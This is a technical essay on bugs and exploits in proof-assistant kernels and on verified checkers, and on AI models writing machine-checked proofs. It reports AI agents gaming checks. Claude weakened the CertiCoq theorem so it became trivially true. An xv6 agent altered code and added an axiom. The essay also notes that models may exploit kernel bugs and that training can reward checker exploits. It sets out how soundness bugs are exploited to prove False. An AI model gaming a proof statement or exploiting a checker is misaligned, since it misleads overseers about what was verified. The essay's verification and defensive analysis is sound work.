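None of the other 48 fixed bugs were found this way, but Coq's developers recorded for many of their bugs whether a second checker would have caught them. Coqchk did not have 23 of the 49 bugs and shared nine, and the list is unclear about the other 17. Most of the 23 were in the two fast evaluators, which coqchk leaves out. Coqchk also catches two of the unfixed bugs, which can hide the use of an unsafe setting from Coq's list of assumptions. VulnCheck confirms this for one of them.

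The Lean bugs of 2026 give a more direct test, because nanoda shares no code with the official proof kernel.

| Fault in Lean | Second checkers |
|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments (the Collatz bug) | A week-old nanoda accepted the false proof, and lean4lean had the same bug |
| The first six faults from the OpenAI audit | Nanoda caught all of them |
| Wrong answer about what is a statement | Nanoda accepted the false proof, but Lean's developers believe lean4lean is free of the bug |
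| Memory of equal expressions | Nanoda rejected both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent produced |
| Overflowing reference counter | Nanoda was not affected |
| Errors in old versions of GMP | Checkers that do not use GMP were not affected |

De Moura's August 1 statement that nanoda had caught all the bugs from the audit covers only the first six. Three weeks later, it was no longer true of all the bugs the search had found. Still, nanoda would have stopped most of the known attacks, which matters more to a recipient of untrusted proofs than the single catch in ordinary use. Honest users seldom trigger a soundness bug, so a second checker rarely has one to catch in their work.

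The Collatz case also shows that using two checkers gives less protection than one might expect, even when their bugs are unrelated. If the first checker skips part of a proof, an attacker can fill that part with steps that the second checker wrongly accepts. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, but that users need current versions of both programs.

The Lean FRO plans to make outside checking routine. Its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 includes a mode in which Lean builds a project without running the official proof kernel, so users have to run a separate check with a checker of their choice.

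### What bug counts can show

As of March 2026, people had found seven proofs of False for Rocq and none for official Lean. This difference did not show that Lean was safer, since Lean already contained the Collatz bug, which Lutra Security lists as affecting all versions before 4.32.2. By the end of August, Lean's developers had fixed at least seven soundness bugs. More people were searching the proof kernel by then, using stronger models; the kernel itself had not become worse since March.

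The number of known bugs also depends heavily on individual effort. Gilbert found or helped find ten of the 49 fixed bugs on Coq's list, and Guillaume Melquiond another seven, nearly all in the fast evaluators. Without their work, the list would be about a third shorter, but Coq would be less sound. Keeping a public list also makes a project look worse than one that keeps none.

The entries vary widely in seriousness. Some require a specially made plugin or a corrupted file, while the multiplication bug gave wrong results to anyone who used big numbers on an affected machine. A long period without reports is weak evidence of safety. A change made in May 2006 introduced a fault in Coq's treatment of universe levels, which the developers fixed in August 2019.

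Of the 49 bugs, 34 were in the evaluators, universe levels, modules or built-in field access. HOL Light's proof kernel has none of these, so it cannot have bugs of those kinds. This supports Paulson's case for a small logic better than a comparison of bug totals would, because HOL Light has far fewer users than Rocq or Lean and attackers have less reason to look for bugs in it.

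## Proving that the checker follows its logic

The Collatz bug and most other faults in Lean's proof kernel were programming mistakes, not flaws in the logic. A formal proof about the checker can rule out such mistakes only if it covers every step from the logic to the running program.

| Possible gap | Proof that closes it |
|---|---|
| The rules derive something false | A soundness proof, which shows that the rules lead only to true statements |
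| The checker's design departs from the rules | A proof that every statement the design accepts has a derivation |
| The source code departs from the design | A refinement proof, based on a formal definition of the programming language |
| The machine code departs from the source code | A correctness proof for the compiler |

A soundness proof usually relies on a model, a mathematical structure in which every statement is either true or false. If the axioms are true in the model and each rule derives only true statements from true ones, the rules can never derive False.

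An attacker needs only one gap. For example, Adams's string forgery in HOL Light worked even though the logic and the design of the proof kernel were sound.

### Arthan's specification of a proof tool

Arthan's *On Formal Specification of a Proof Tool* (1991) describes work at ICL, a British computer company that planned to sell a version of HOL to industry. Commercial proofs contained millions of steps, too many for people to read, so customers would have to trust the program that checked them.

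Arthan wrote the specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and used first-order logic instead of HOL to keep the example short. The tool's state has three parts: the set T of axioms and definitions that the user has introduced, the subset of T that are definitions, and the set R of theorems recorded so far. Let Cons(T) be the set of everything that follows from T by the rules. Arthan's first requirement is that every command preserves the following property, where T′ and R′ are the sets after the command:

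if R ⊆ Cons(T), then R′ ⊆ Cons(T′).

A tool that starts with no theorems will then record only statements that follow from its axioms and definitions.

The second requirement is that a user may define a new function only after proving that suitable values exist. To define ceil(x), which rounds x up to a whole number, the user first has to prove that for every x there is a whole number c, at least as large as x, such that every whole number below c is also below x. The tool may then add this statement as a definition, with ceil(x) in place of c. This definition cannot cause a contradiction, because any model of the old theory already contains the values that ceil needs. The tool must keep definitions separate from axioms, because an arbitrary axiom can cause a contradiction.

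A tool that refused every command would meet both requirements. Arthan deliberately did not require the tool to be useful, because the aim was only to show that nobody could use it to prove False. Proving that it did everything users wanted would have been impractical.

Arthan then designed a proof kernel with three tables, for axioms, definitions and theorems. An inference command can add a formula to the theorem table only if the formula is an axiom or definition, or follows by one of the two inference rules from formulas already in the table. Arthan conjectured that this design meets both requirements, and sketched how to reduce the conjecture to two smaller ones, about inference and about definitions. The paper proves none of these conjectures. A tool had checked that the specification was well-typed, but Arthan expected a proof to expose flaws in the design and perhaps in the specification.

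The specification contained flaws. According to an erratum, a reader named Ceri Rees found that the definition of matching, on which substitution depends, fails whenever a variable occurs twice. Under that definition, x = x does not match 1 = 1. The printed conjecture about definitions is also wrong, because its condition should compare the definitions before and after a command but instead compares the definitions after the command with themselves. The condition is therefore never true, and the conjecture holds for any design. A proof assistant would immediately accept a proof of it, so only a careful reader could catch the error.

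The program itself was even further from being proved correct. Arthan gave a fragment of it in Standard ML and explained that a proof would also need a function that interprets each state of the program as a state of the design, and a formal definition of the programming language. The design was also too simple, because it stores every theorem in a table, whereas an LCF-style prover lets users keep theorems in any variable of their programs. A faithful design would have had to describe the memory of a running ML program. Until there was a proof that the code matched the design, users had to trust the programmers that it did.

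Later projects closed more of the gaps, though often with assumptions or omissions.

| System | Rules are sound | Design follows rules | Source code matches | Machine code matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's core (2006) | Yes, without definitions | Yes | No | No |
| Milawa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MetaRocq | Assumed in part | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Lean4Lean | On paper | Partly | Yes | No |
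| Con-leche | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Con-ron | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

MetaRocq, Lean4Lean and con-leche have no separate design because they are written in the language of a proof assistant, which can reason about their source code directly.

### Harrison's proof and Gödel's limit

*Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) aimed to prove that HOL's logic is correct and that the 400 lines of OCaml in HOL Light's proof kernel implement it. Harrison translated the OCaml data types and functions into HOL by hand, with small changes, and proved in HOL Light that the translated version derives only true statements. The translation, which Harrison called "imperfect but quite detailed", left out the rules for definitions. Those rules had been unsound in the first versions of HOL. No formal proof connected the translation to the OCaml code, so the work did not rule out attacks like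 Adams's.

Harrison also faced the limit set by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent logic capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Proving in HOL that its own rules never derive False would prove HOL consistent, so it is possible only if HOL is inconsistent.

Harrison therefore proved two weaker results. He proved in ordinary HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent, and he proved in HOL with one additional axiom that all of HOL is consistent.

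The extra axiom is about the size of Harrison's model, in which each type is a set and A → B is the set of all functions from A to B. The type bool has 2 elements, bool → bool has 4, and (bool → bool) → bool has 2⁴ = 16. There is no largest type, so the model needs a collection big enough to hold all the types at once.

Without the axiom of infinity, every type in the model can be finite. The set of whole numbers is then large enough to hold the model, because a set with n elements has 2ⁿ subsets, which is still finite. HOL has a type of whole numbers, so it can construct this model itself.

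The axiom of infinity gives HOL an infinite type N. The type N → bool is larger than N, (N → bool) → bool is larger still, and so on. HOL can construct each of these types but cannot prove that any single type is larger than all of them. Harrison adds an axiom that such a type exists. Apart from this, the two proofs are identical.

The stronger logic cannot prove its own consistency either, so every such project has to assume something without proof. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), who extended this work so that HOL could reason about its own theorems, assumed that a "large enough" type exists. They tried to make this equivalent to a standard assumption in set theory, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size that the usual set operations cannot reach from smaller ones. The model for Lean needs any finite number of these cardinals.

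The known bugs in proof kernels came from missing conditions, faulty substitution and careless definitions, not from contradictions in set theory. A proof like Harrison's excludes such errors from whatever it covers. Because it uses a logic stronger than HOL, though, it will hardly reassure someone who doubts that HOL is consistent.

### Milawa and Candle

Gödel's theorem allows a checker to verify a proof that another checker accepts no additional formulas. Jared Davis used this in Milawa, a theorem prover he presented in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only primitive steps. Davis used it to check a proof that a more capable checker accepts a formula only if a primitive proof of that formula exists. The more capable checker then checked a similar proof about its successor, and so on up to a checker that could apply powerful automatic methods in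 a single step. These proofs show that the last checker is as reliable as the first, but not that Milawa's logic is consistent.

Magnus Myreen and Davis later used HOL4, another descendant of the original HOL, to complete the proof. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that the machine code that runs Milawa, including its Lisp system, accepts only true statements. They needed no additional axiom because Milawa's logic is much weaker than HOL.

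For HOL, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's proof to the rules for definitions. In ordinary HOL, the meaning of a constant depends on a separate list of definitions. They first proved soundness for a variant in which each constant includes its own definition, then translated ordinary HOL into that variant. They also wrote a version of HOL Light's proof kernel in CakeML, a dialect of ML with a formal definition and a verified compiler.

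CakeML supplied the proven link that Arthan had lacked between a function defined in logic and the machine code that runs. One of its tools turns a function defined in HOL4 into CakeML source code and proves that the code computes that function. The compiler's correctness theorem guarantees that the machine code behaves like the source code, except that it may run out of memory and stop. The developers also ran the compiler on itself inside HOL4, so the theorem covers the compiler's own machine code.

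A verified proof kernel is not enough for an interactive prover, because users keep adding ML programs while it runs. So Candle, a clone of HOL Light published in 2022, contains the CakeML compiler and compiles each new program as the user enters it. Its main theorem is that, whatever the user types, every theorem the system exports is valid in higher-order logic. Proving this required showing that no CakeML program can create a theorem except through the proof kernel. That would have been impossible if CakeML had a function like Obj.magic or let programs alter strings inside a theorem.

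Candle still depends on an assumption about set theory that HOL4 cannot prove. It also depends on a formal description of the processor and on HOL4, whose own proof kernel nobody had verified in this way.

### MetaRocq

Rocq and Lean are harder to verify than HOL because their proof kernels do more. MetaRocq is a project to write a type checker for Rocq in Rocq and prove it correct. Its developers proved that the checker accepts all well-typed expressions and no others. While working on a lemma about removing unused variables from a proof's context, they found a bug in Rocq.

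Their proof assumes that calculations in Rocq always terminate. This assumption implies that Rocq is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove it. They also took the guard condition for recursive functions as given, although this part of Rocq has had several soundness bugs.

MetaRocq also does not cover the whole language. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that MetaRocq cannot yet check Rocq's standard library. One reason is that it lacks a rule that treats a function f as equal to the function that takes x to f(x).

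### Lean4Lean

In an online discussion of what a correctness proof for Lean would require (Carneiro, Song and colleagues, 2023), Mario Carneiro named two theorems. The first is that everything the proof kernel accepts is a theorem of Lean's type theory, and the second is that this theory has a model in set theory. Carneiro worried more about the first, because a big program leaves "a lot of room for trivial errors", and the Lean bugs of 2026 confirmed his concern.

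Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean to follow the official proof kernel closely, so that a proof about Lean4Lean would also be evidence about the official kernel. In his tests, it took 59 minutes to check Mathlib, compared with 45 for the official kernel. He wrote a complete checker before starting to verify it, whereas MetaRocq's developers began with the proofs.

Carneiro has proved the following about the main functions:

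- If the function that compares two expressions returns "equal", Lean's theory also makes them equal.
- If the evaluator simplifies an expression, the result equals the original.
- If the type checker assigns a type to an expression, the expression has that type.

These statements do not cover cases where a function stops before finishing, which happens in Lean4Lean after 1,000 nested calls. Carneiro needed a limit because calculations in Lean's theory do not always terminate. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand constructed an expression that Lean can keep simplifying forever. The limit is high enough for everything in Mathlib.

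The published proof leaves out inductive types, access to the fields of a structure, and the step that adds a new declaration to the environment. It therefore shows that Lean4Lean can check an expression against a fixed list of earlier declarations, but not that it extends the list safely. The Collatz bug was in the unverified code for inductive types, which Carneiro had ported, along with the bug, from the official proof kernel. De Moura says that trying to finish the proof would have exposed the bug.

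The verification also depends on a conjecture that every expression in Lean has only one type, apart from different ways of writing that type. Carneiro published a proof in 2019 but later found a mistake in it. The proof sorts derivations into levels and assumes that substituting an expression of level j into one of level i gives a result of level at most max(i, j), but the level can be as high as i + j. Carneiro still believes the conjecture. Lean's consistency doesn't depend on it, because there are other ways to construct the model.

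Although the work is unfinished, it uncovered a soundness bug in Lean. Lean stores some facts about each expression in a 64-bit number, with a 20-bit field for how far the expression's unbound variables reach. The proof kernel uses this field to decide quickly whether a function ignores its argument. If the value did not fit, Lean printed an error message and continued with 0, which means "no unbound variables". Carneiro noticed this because he could not prove that the field was always correct.

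A similar field for universe levels made the bug exploitable. The level max(0, u) is the same as u, so an attacker could wrap u in 2²⁴ such layers, about 17 million, without changing its meaning. This overflowed the field, so Lean handled the expression as if it contained no variable and treated the wrapped versions of two different levels, u and v, as equal. From this, the attacker could prove that levels 0 and 1 are the same, which leads to a contradiction.

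Lean now crashes when the value is too large, but the old definition of the field is still partly visible in the logic, and it implies that the stored value is always below 2²⁰. The true value has no such limit, so Lean4Lean's assumption that the two always agree is false, and Carneiro calls it unsound. No expression that Lean can build violates the assumption, so it is unlikely to hide a real bug. But anything can be proved from a false assumption, so the theorems that use this one do not give a complete guarantee until Carneiro removes it.

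### Con-leche and con-ron

In October 2026 de Moura announced con-leche, the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and comes with a consistency proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO.

Here, "consistent" means that every environment con-leche accepts (a list of definitions and theorems) has a model in set theory. Each theorem is true in that model, and False is not true in any model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. Taken literally, this also means that con-leche must reject an environment with a contradictory axiom, because it has no model. The consistency proof follows Carneiro's model of Lean's type theory and assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent.

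Like Arthan's requirements, the theorem covers only what the checker accepts. A program that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem, so tests have to show that con-leche is useful. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. In the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche had given no wrong results by late November, but it declined 9 of the 247 tests that have a right answer. One of the 9 is a valid 863-megabyte export that the official proof kernel checks in two and a half minutes.

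Verification did not make con-leche slow. To check Mathlib, it needed 69% as many instructions as the official proof kernel at its release, and about half as many by late November. The Arena calculates the Mathlib processor times below from the number of instructions.

| Checker | Language | Time for Mathlib | State of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 1.05 minutes | None |
| con-ron | Rust | 9.55 minutes | Refinement proof |
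| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 minutes | Consistency proof |
| Official proof kernel | C++ | 33.7 minutes | None |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | Partial |

A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a false theorem, because the consistency proof covers only the source code. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. If con-ron accepts a proof, con-leche's algorithm accepts it too, so con-ron has the same guarantee without a new consistency proof.

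The proof also has to be updated as Lean changes. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official proof kernel, and Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof. If a change made the logic unsound, the repair should fail, which would reveal the problem before it reached Lean's users. De Moura expects the verification of Lean4Lean to be complete within a few months of October. That proof would be better evidence about the official proof kernel, since Lean4Lean follows the kernel's code much more closely than con-leche does.

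### Is the proof circular?

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, but people want con-leche partly because that kernel has had soundness bugs. Such a bug could have let the kernel accept the consistency theorem even if it is false.

Relying on the official proof kernel to check the consistency proof is a weakness, but a smaller one than it looks. A bug in the kernel makes the consistency proof wrong only if the proof triggers it, which proofs written in good faith seldom do. The consistency proof is also a single fixed file that people can examine at leisure and recheck after each bug fix, whereas an ordinary checker has to withstand every file an attacker may send it.

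Claude wrote the proof, however, so it deserves the same suspicion as any other output of a language model. A model that could not finish the proof might have exploited a bug in the proof kernel to get a false proof accepted. The best defence is to run other checkers on the proof. The Lean Kernel Arena has a 669-megabyte test named con-leche, which the checkers nanoda and Lean4Lean both accept. If this export includes the consistency proof, as its name and size suggest, a forgery would have to exploit bugs in the proof kernel and both of these checkers.

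Con-leche accepts the test as well, which adds little. A checker that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own correctness.

Checking the proof elsewhere does not help if its statement is wrong. Someone has to read the definitions of "environment", "accepts" and "model" and decide whether they mean what de Moura says. Arthan's misprinted conjecture shows how easily such a statement can become trivial.

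Candle's developers checked their proof in HOL4, which is a different program from Candle, so they avoided the most direct form of circularity. But they too relied on a checker that nobody had verified. Rechecking their proof in Candle would not remove this problem, for the same reason as with con-leche.

### What remains trusted

A user who accepts a theorem because con-leche accepts it still relies on the following:

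- The consistency theorem states the right property, and the set theory behind it is consistent.
- At least one of the programs that checked the consistency proof was right to accept it.
- Lean's compiler and runtime, including the library for large numbers, run con-leche correctly.
- The operating system and hardware work. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that this applies to any check of an exported proof.

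Running con-ron as well as con-leche mainly helps guard against faults in the compiler and runtime, because Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The pair is harder to attack than the two checkers that accepted the Collatz "disproof". Con-leche and con-ron have proofs that exclude ordinary mistakes in the checking code, so an attacker would need a file that triggers a suitable fault in each program's compiler or runtime.

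Con-ron's guarantee comes from con-leche's consistency proof, so the two checkers are not fully independent. An error in that proof or in its definitions would affect both. Con-ron's guarantee also depends on Aeneas representing the Rust program correctly in Lean. Nanoda shares none of con-leche's code or proofs and could catch an error of this kind, although nobody has proved nanoda correct.

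## Programs written by language models or found by search

Language models wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, and they helped to write Keel. In 2026 they have also proved theorems about compilers, operating systems and GPU code. The workflow is much the same in every project:

1. Someone fixes the statement that the generator has to prove, ideally where the generator cannot change it.
2. The generator writes the program and a proof, or only the proof if the program already exists.
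3. The checker tests the proof.
4. If the check fails, the generator receives the error message and tries again, until a proof passes or the budget runs out.

Repeated attempts are risky when programs are checked only with ordinary tests. If each wrong program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, one will probably pass within a few thousand tries. A sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof, however many the generator submits.

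### A compiler proof with human guidance

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved part of the CertiCoq compiler correct. CertiCoq translates programs from Rocq's own language into C. One of its steps names every intermediate result, so that f (g x) becomes "let y = g x in f y". The theorem states that if the original program finishes with a value, the translated program finishes with a matching one.

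Human experts had taken several months to prove a related step correct, and Claude used their proof as a template. According to the published abstract, Paraskevopoulou and Claude finished the new proof in 94.5 hours. It has about 6,000 lines of Rocq, compared with 4,200 for the human proof. The preprint's file-by-file breakdown gives higher totals, 7,783 and 5,294. By either count, Claude's proof is 40 to 50% longer.

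Paraskevopoulou guided the proof throughout but wrote none of it apart from two small repairs. Claude first tried to complete an abandoned proof of 1,200 lines and got stuck, so Paraskevopoulou had it start again from the template. Its first version of the main theorem did not cover the code that runs after the translated fragment, which made the theorem useless for larger programs. Claude corrected this when told. Paraskevopoulou also chose the order of the cases and explained some arguments in words, but often left Claude to work alone for hours. Nobody recorded how much human time this took, so the comparison with "several months" is rough.

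The most worrying incident concerned programs that run forever. The human proof had shown that if a program is still running after n steps, its translation is still running after m steps, for some m ≥ n. This cannot hold for the new step, because the translated program can take fewer steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps before translation and two after it. Claude found this counterexample, but it also removed the condition m ≥ n from the theorem and set m to 0. Every program is still running after zero steps, so the new statement was trivially true. Paraskevopoulou caught the change only while proving a later theorem. The finished result covers only programs that terminate.

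### Proofs about machine code

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report a much larger proof, about MIT's small operating system xv6. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. They used Claude Code agents to produce 1.6 million lines of Rocq in 102 days, about 180 lines per instruction. Appel's project on foundational proof-carrying code, which also proved theorems about the bytes that the processor runs, had about 143,400 lines after six years.

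The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem holds even when several processors work at once and when power fails at any moment. It does not guarantee that anything appears, but users can check that by running the system. They have to trust Rocq and the model of the computer, but not the C compiler. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V processor model. The RISC-V bug could bring back a memory mapping that another processor had just deleted.

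Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework and the main abstractions, using prompts that totaled about three times the length of their paper. The agents wrote proofs and drafted specifications for individual functions. Nobody has to trust those specifications, because they do not appear in the final theorem, and the theorem's proof would fail if an error in one of them mattered.

The agents still needed supervision. One could not prove a file-system function correct because of a bug it had not noticed, so it changed the xv6 code and added an axiom. Another problem was that the theorem about crashes assumed the computer restarted each time with a fresh disk, which made the theorem worthless. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read all of it. They found that agents behaved better when each function's specification and proof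 were in separate files, with clear rules about which file to leave alone.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied Claude to the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The statements to be proved came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Using existing tests avoids writing specifications by hand, but each proof covers only the code its test can reach.

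OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

These theorems are about RISC-V programs, while most people run the libraries on other processors and with a different C library, glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for that harder setting. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 used AI models and expert guidance to build a Lean model of 64-bit x86 programs under Linux. The proof follows a complete program from launch through glibc's start-up code to exit. Even start-up is complicated, because the string comparison that glibc selected for their processor has 316 instructions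 and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in the simple RISC-V version.

Leip states that every run that reaches the program's main function ends as specified, but that a run may crash during start-up. The theorem also assumes one particular processor model, and that Linux never refuses the program memory. A program that always crashed during start-up could satisfy the theorem, so here too somebody has to run the program to check that it starts.

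In *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (2026), Klaus describes a proof about the source code of Binder, which carries messages between apps and system services on Android phones. The company Runtime Verification first asked Binder's maintainer what was worth proving. It then used AI provers to show that the code that reads incoming messages never crashes and returns either a valid object or an error for any input. The translation tool could not handle one Rust feature, so the team replaced that feature with a 40-byte array and added checks that the layout matches the original. The theorem therefore applies to a slightly modified program, and it also depends on an extra axiom about the sizes of data types.

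### Proving GPU programs equivalent to a reference

The statement is easier to fix when a simple version of the program already exists. In *LARK* (2026), Zhang, Nie and colleagues prove that a fast program for a graphics processor (GPU) computes the same result as a short reference in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. LARK works in five stages:

1. Before any program arrives, experts fix a Lean model of the GPU and test the meaning of each instruction against real hardware.
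2. A translator reads the program into Lean. To catch misreadings, LARK prints the result back as text and compares it with the original, byte for byte.
3. LARK proves that the program has no data races, which occur when one thread writes data that another thread is using.
4. An agent reorganises the long list of instructions into blocks and loops, and proves that this version behaves identically.
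5. Agents prove that the reorganised version matches the PyTorch reference.

Stage 3 is necessary because the Lean model runs threads one after another, while a GPU runs them together. The program's barriers, points where threads wait for each other, divide the run into phases. Let W(u) be the set of locations that thread u writes during a phase and R(u) the set it reads. For any two different threads u and v, LARK has to prove

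W(u) ∩ W(v) = ∅ and W(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

The order of the threads then makes no difference, so the model and the GPU give the same result. For this last step, Zhang and colleagues rely on a known theorem that they did not prove in Lean.

One example in LARK multiplies matrices by repeatedly copying a block of numbers into shared memory and working on it. If the barrier before the next copy is missing, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slow one still needs. The program may still pass every test if the threads happen to finish in time on the GPU being used. In LARK, the proof for stage 3 fails and identifies the affected memory location.

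Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on 12 basic programs in each of three GPU languages. The best of four models, GLM 5.3, proved 10, 9 and 10 of them correct, while the two weakest proved 3 in each language. On a harder set of five programs, Opus 5.5 proved all five and GLM 5.3 proved one. In PTX, Nvidia's low-level language, GLM 5.3 used an average of 315 million input tokens per successful proof. When a model failed to prove a program correct, it had usually run out of attempts or money, so the failure did not show that the program was wrong.

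LARK also rejected all 42 programs into which Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced an error. It verified nine of ten programs adapted from public libraries. The tenth had a real data race, but a harmless one, because the program discards the value it reads. The adaptation slightly changed the meaning of nine of the ten, for example by treating 64-bit indices as 32-bit, so the theorems do not apply exactly to the published code.

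LARK treats all numbers as exact and does not model rounding or overflow. Its model also has unlimited memory, so a certificate does not rule out writes beyond the memory the host has set aside. By contrast, the proofs for Necula and Lee's packet filters established that memory accesses were safe but not that the filters chose the right packets.

| Project | Who wrote the statement | Who wrote the program | Who wrote the proof |
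|---|---|---|---|
| CertiCoq step | Claude, with corrections by Paraskevopoulou | CertiCoq's developers | Claude |
| xv6 | Kaashoek and Zeldovich, with agents | xv6's developers | Claude agents |
| 123 libraries | Converted from existing fuzz tests | The libraries' developers | Claude |
| Binder | Runtime Verification, from the maintainer's request | Binder's developers | AI provers, where possible |
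| LARK | An agent translated the PyTorch reference; fixed definitions supply the rest | A language model or a person | Agents |

### Benchmarks for verified code

Verina is a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of them, but complete proofs for only 4.9%.

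Later systems did much better, mainly by letting models respond to error messages. *WybeCoder* (March 2026) solved 64.6% with GPT-5, using 16 agents per task with up to 32 turns each. *P³* (August 2026) raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 59.3% to 72.0% by having it plan the program and the proof together before writing either. The setups differ too much for a strict ranking, and all these models are older than the Opus 5.5 used with LARK.

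The success rate also depends on the language. On a collection of 12,504 specifications, models without special training solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus (an extension of Rust) use a solver to find many of the proof steps automatically, whereas in Lean the model has to write more of them itself.

Agents can score well on a benchmark with poor programs. *P³* notes that agents sometimes satisfy a specification with an exponential-time algorithm because the specification doesn't forbid it. When models also write the specification, it has to be checked too. The CLEVER benchmark requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference. If the reference is wrong, an equivalent specification is wrong too, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER's 161 problems, found such errors.

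Most benchmark tasks also bear little resemblance to real software. *AutoSpec* (2026) instead uses existing Rust programs. It translates them into Lean with a fixed tool rather than a language model, which might change their meaning.

### CryptOpt: random search with a verified checker

The generator can also be a random search. CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper and colleagues presented in 2023, uses one to speed up the arithmetic in elliptic-curve cryptography. It starts with a program from Fiat Cryptography, a system that produces such arithmetic with a correctness proof in Coq. The search then works as follows:

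1. CryptOpt translates the program into assembly code.
2. It makes a random change. It may use a different instruction for the same operation, or move an instruction to another place where its inputs are still available.
3. It times the old and new versions on the actual processor and keeps the faster one.
4. After many rounds, an equivalence checker compares the winner with the original program.

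The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. Suppose the original computes 4 · (a + b), and the assembly code adds b to a, then shifts the result left by two places. For the assembly code, the checker gets (b + a) << 2. One rewriting rule puts the terms of a sum in a standard order, and another turns a shift by two places into multiplication by 4. Both expressions are now 4 · (a + b), so the checker accepts the assembly code. If the code shifted by three places instead, the checker would get 8 · (a + b) and reject the code.

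This method suits cryptographic arithmetic, which usually has no branches or loops, so each output is a single expression. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that any two programs the checker accepts as equivalent compute the same results, so CryptOpt doesn't need a new proof for each program. The checker may reject a correct program if its rules are too weak to show that two expressions are equal, but that only wastes the time spent searching.

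In tests on eight processors, CryptOpt's code ran up to 2.56 times as fast as code from standard compilers. It also set speed records on recent Intel processors for Curve25519, which secures much web traffic, and for the curve used by Bitcoin.

A faulty checker would be especially dangerous here because the search selects for speed, and leaving out a necessary step often makes a program faster. CryptOpt reduces this danger by making random changes that are meant to preserve the program's meaning, while a search that could change anything would depend entirely on the checker for correctness.

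In 2025 Denis Mazzucato and colleagues used HOL Light to prove that optimised routines in Amazon's cryptographic library s2n-bignum are equivalent to versions that are easier to verify. LARK extends the comparison to programs with loops and thousands of threads, but it needs a new proof for each program.

### Certificates for neural networks

A trained neural network is itself a program found by search, but it consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which reveal little to a reader. Network verifiers can still prove some facts about it. Many networks are built from sums and the function max(0, x), known as ReLU. Take a tiny network with one ReLU:

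h = max(0, x), y = 2h − x.

Suppose the policy requires y ≤ 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The verifier assumes that y > 1 and looks at two cases:

- If x ≥ 0, then h = x and so y = x. But x ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.
- If x < 0, then h = 0 and so y = −x. But x ≥ −1, so −x ≤ 1, which again contradicts y > 1.

The certificate lists the cases and, for each one, gives multipliers that make the inequalities add up to an impossible statement such as 0 < 0. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities contradict each other. The checker only has to multiply and add, and it can use exact fractions even if the verifier used rounded numbers.

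A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, although a verifier can usually rule out most of them in groups. In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce certificates and tested it on experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Remi Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker for these certificates and proved it correct in the proof assistant Imandra. Verifiers that produce no such certificates have handled networks with more than 100 million weights, but large language models have many billions, so it is far more practical to check the programs they write than to verify the models themselves.

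Ekaterina Komendantskaya introduced the term "proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code" in 2025 for software that combines a neural network with ordinary code. In a self-driving car, for instance, a network verifier might show that the steering command stays within certain limits. A proof assistant could then use this to prove that the car stays on the road. The limits have to mean the same thing in both tools, which is easy to get wrong because networks often work with rescaled numbers. The specification language Vehicle addresses this by translating a single specification for both tools.

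### Training a model against a checker

Rare exploits of the checker matter much more when developers train a model by rewarding it for each proof the checker accepts. If a model finds an exploit once in every million attempts, someone who asks it for a thousand proofs will almost certainly not see one. A training run with ten million attempts will produce about ten, and each reward makes the next one more likely.

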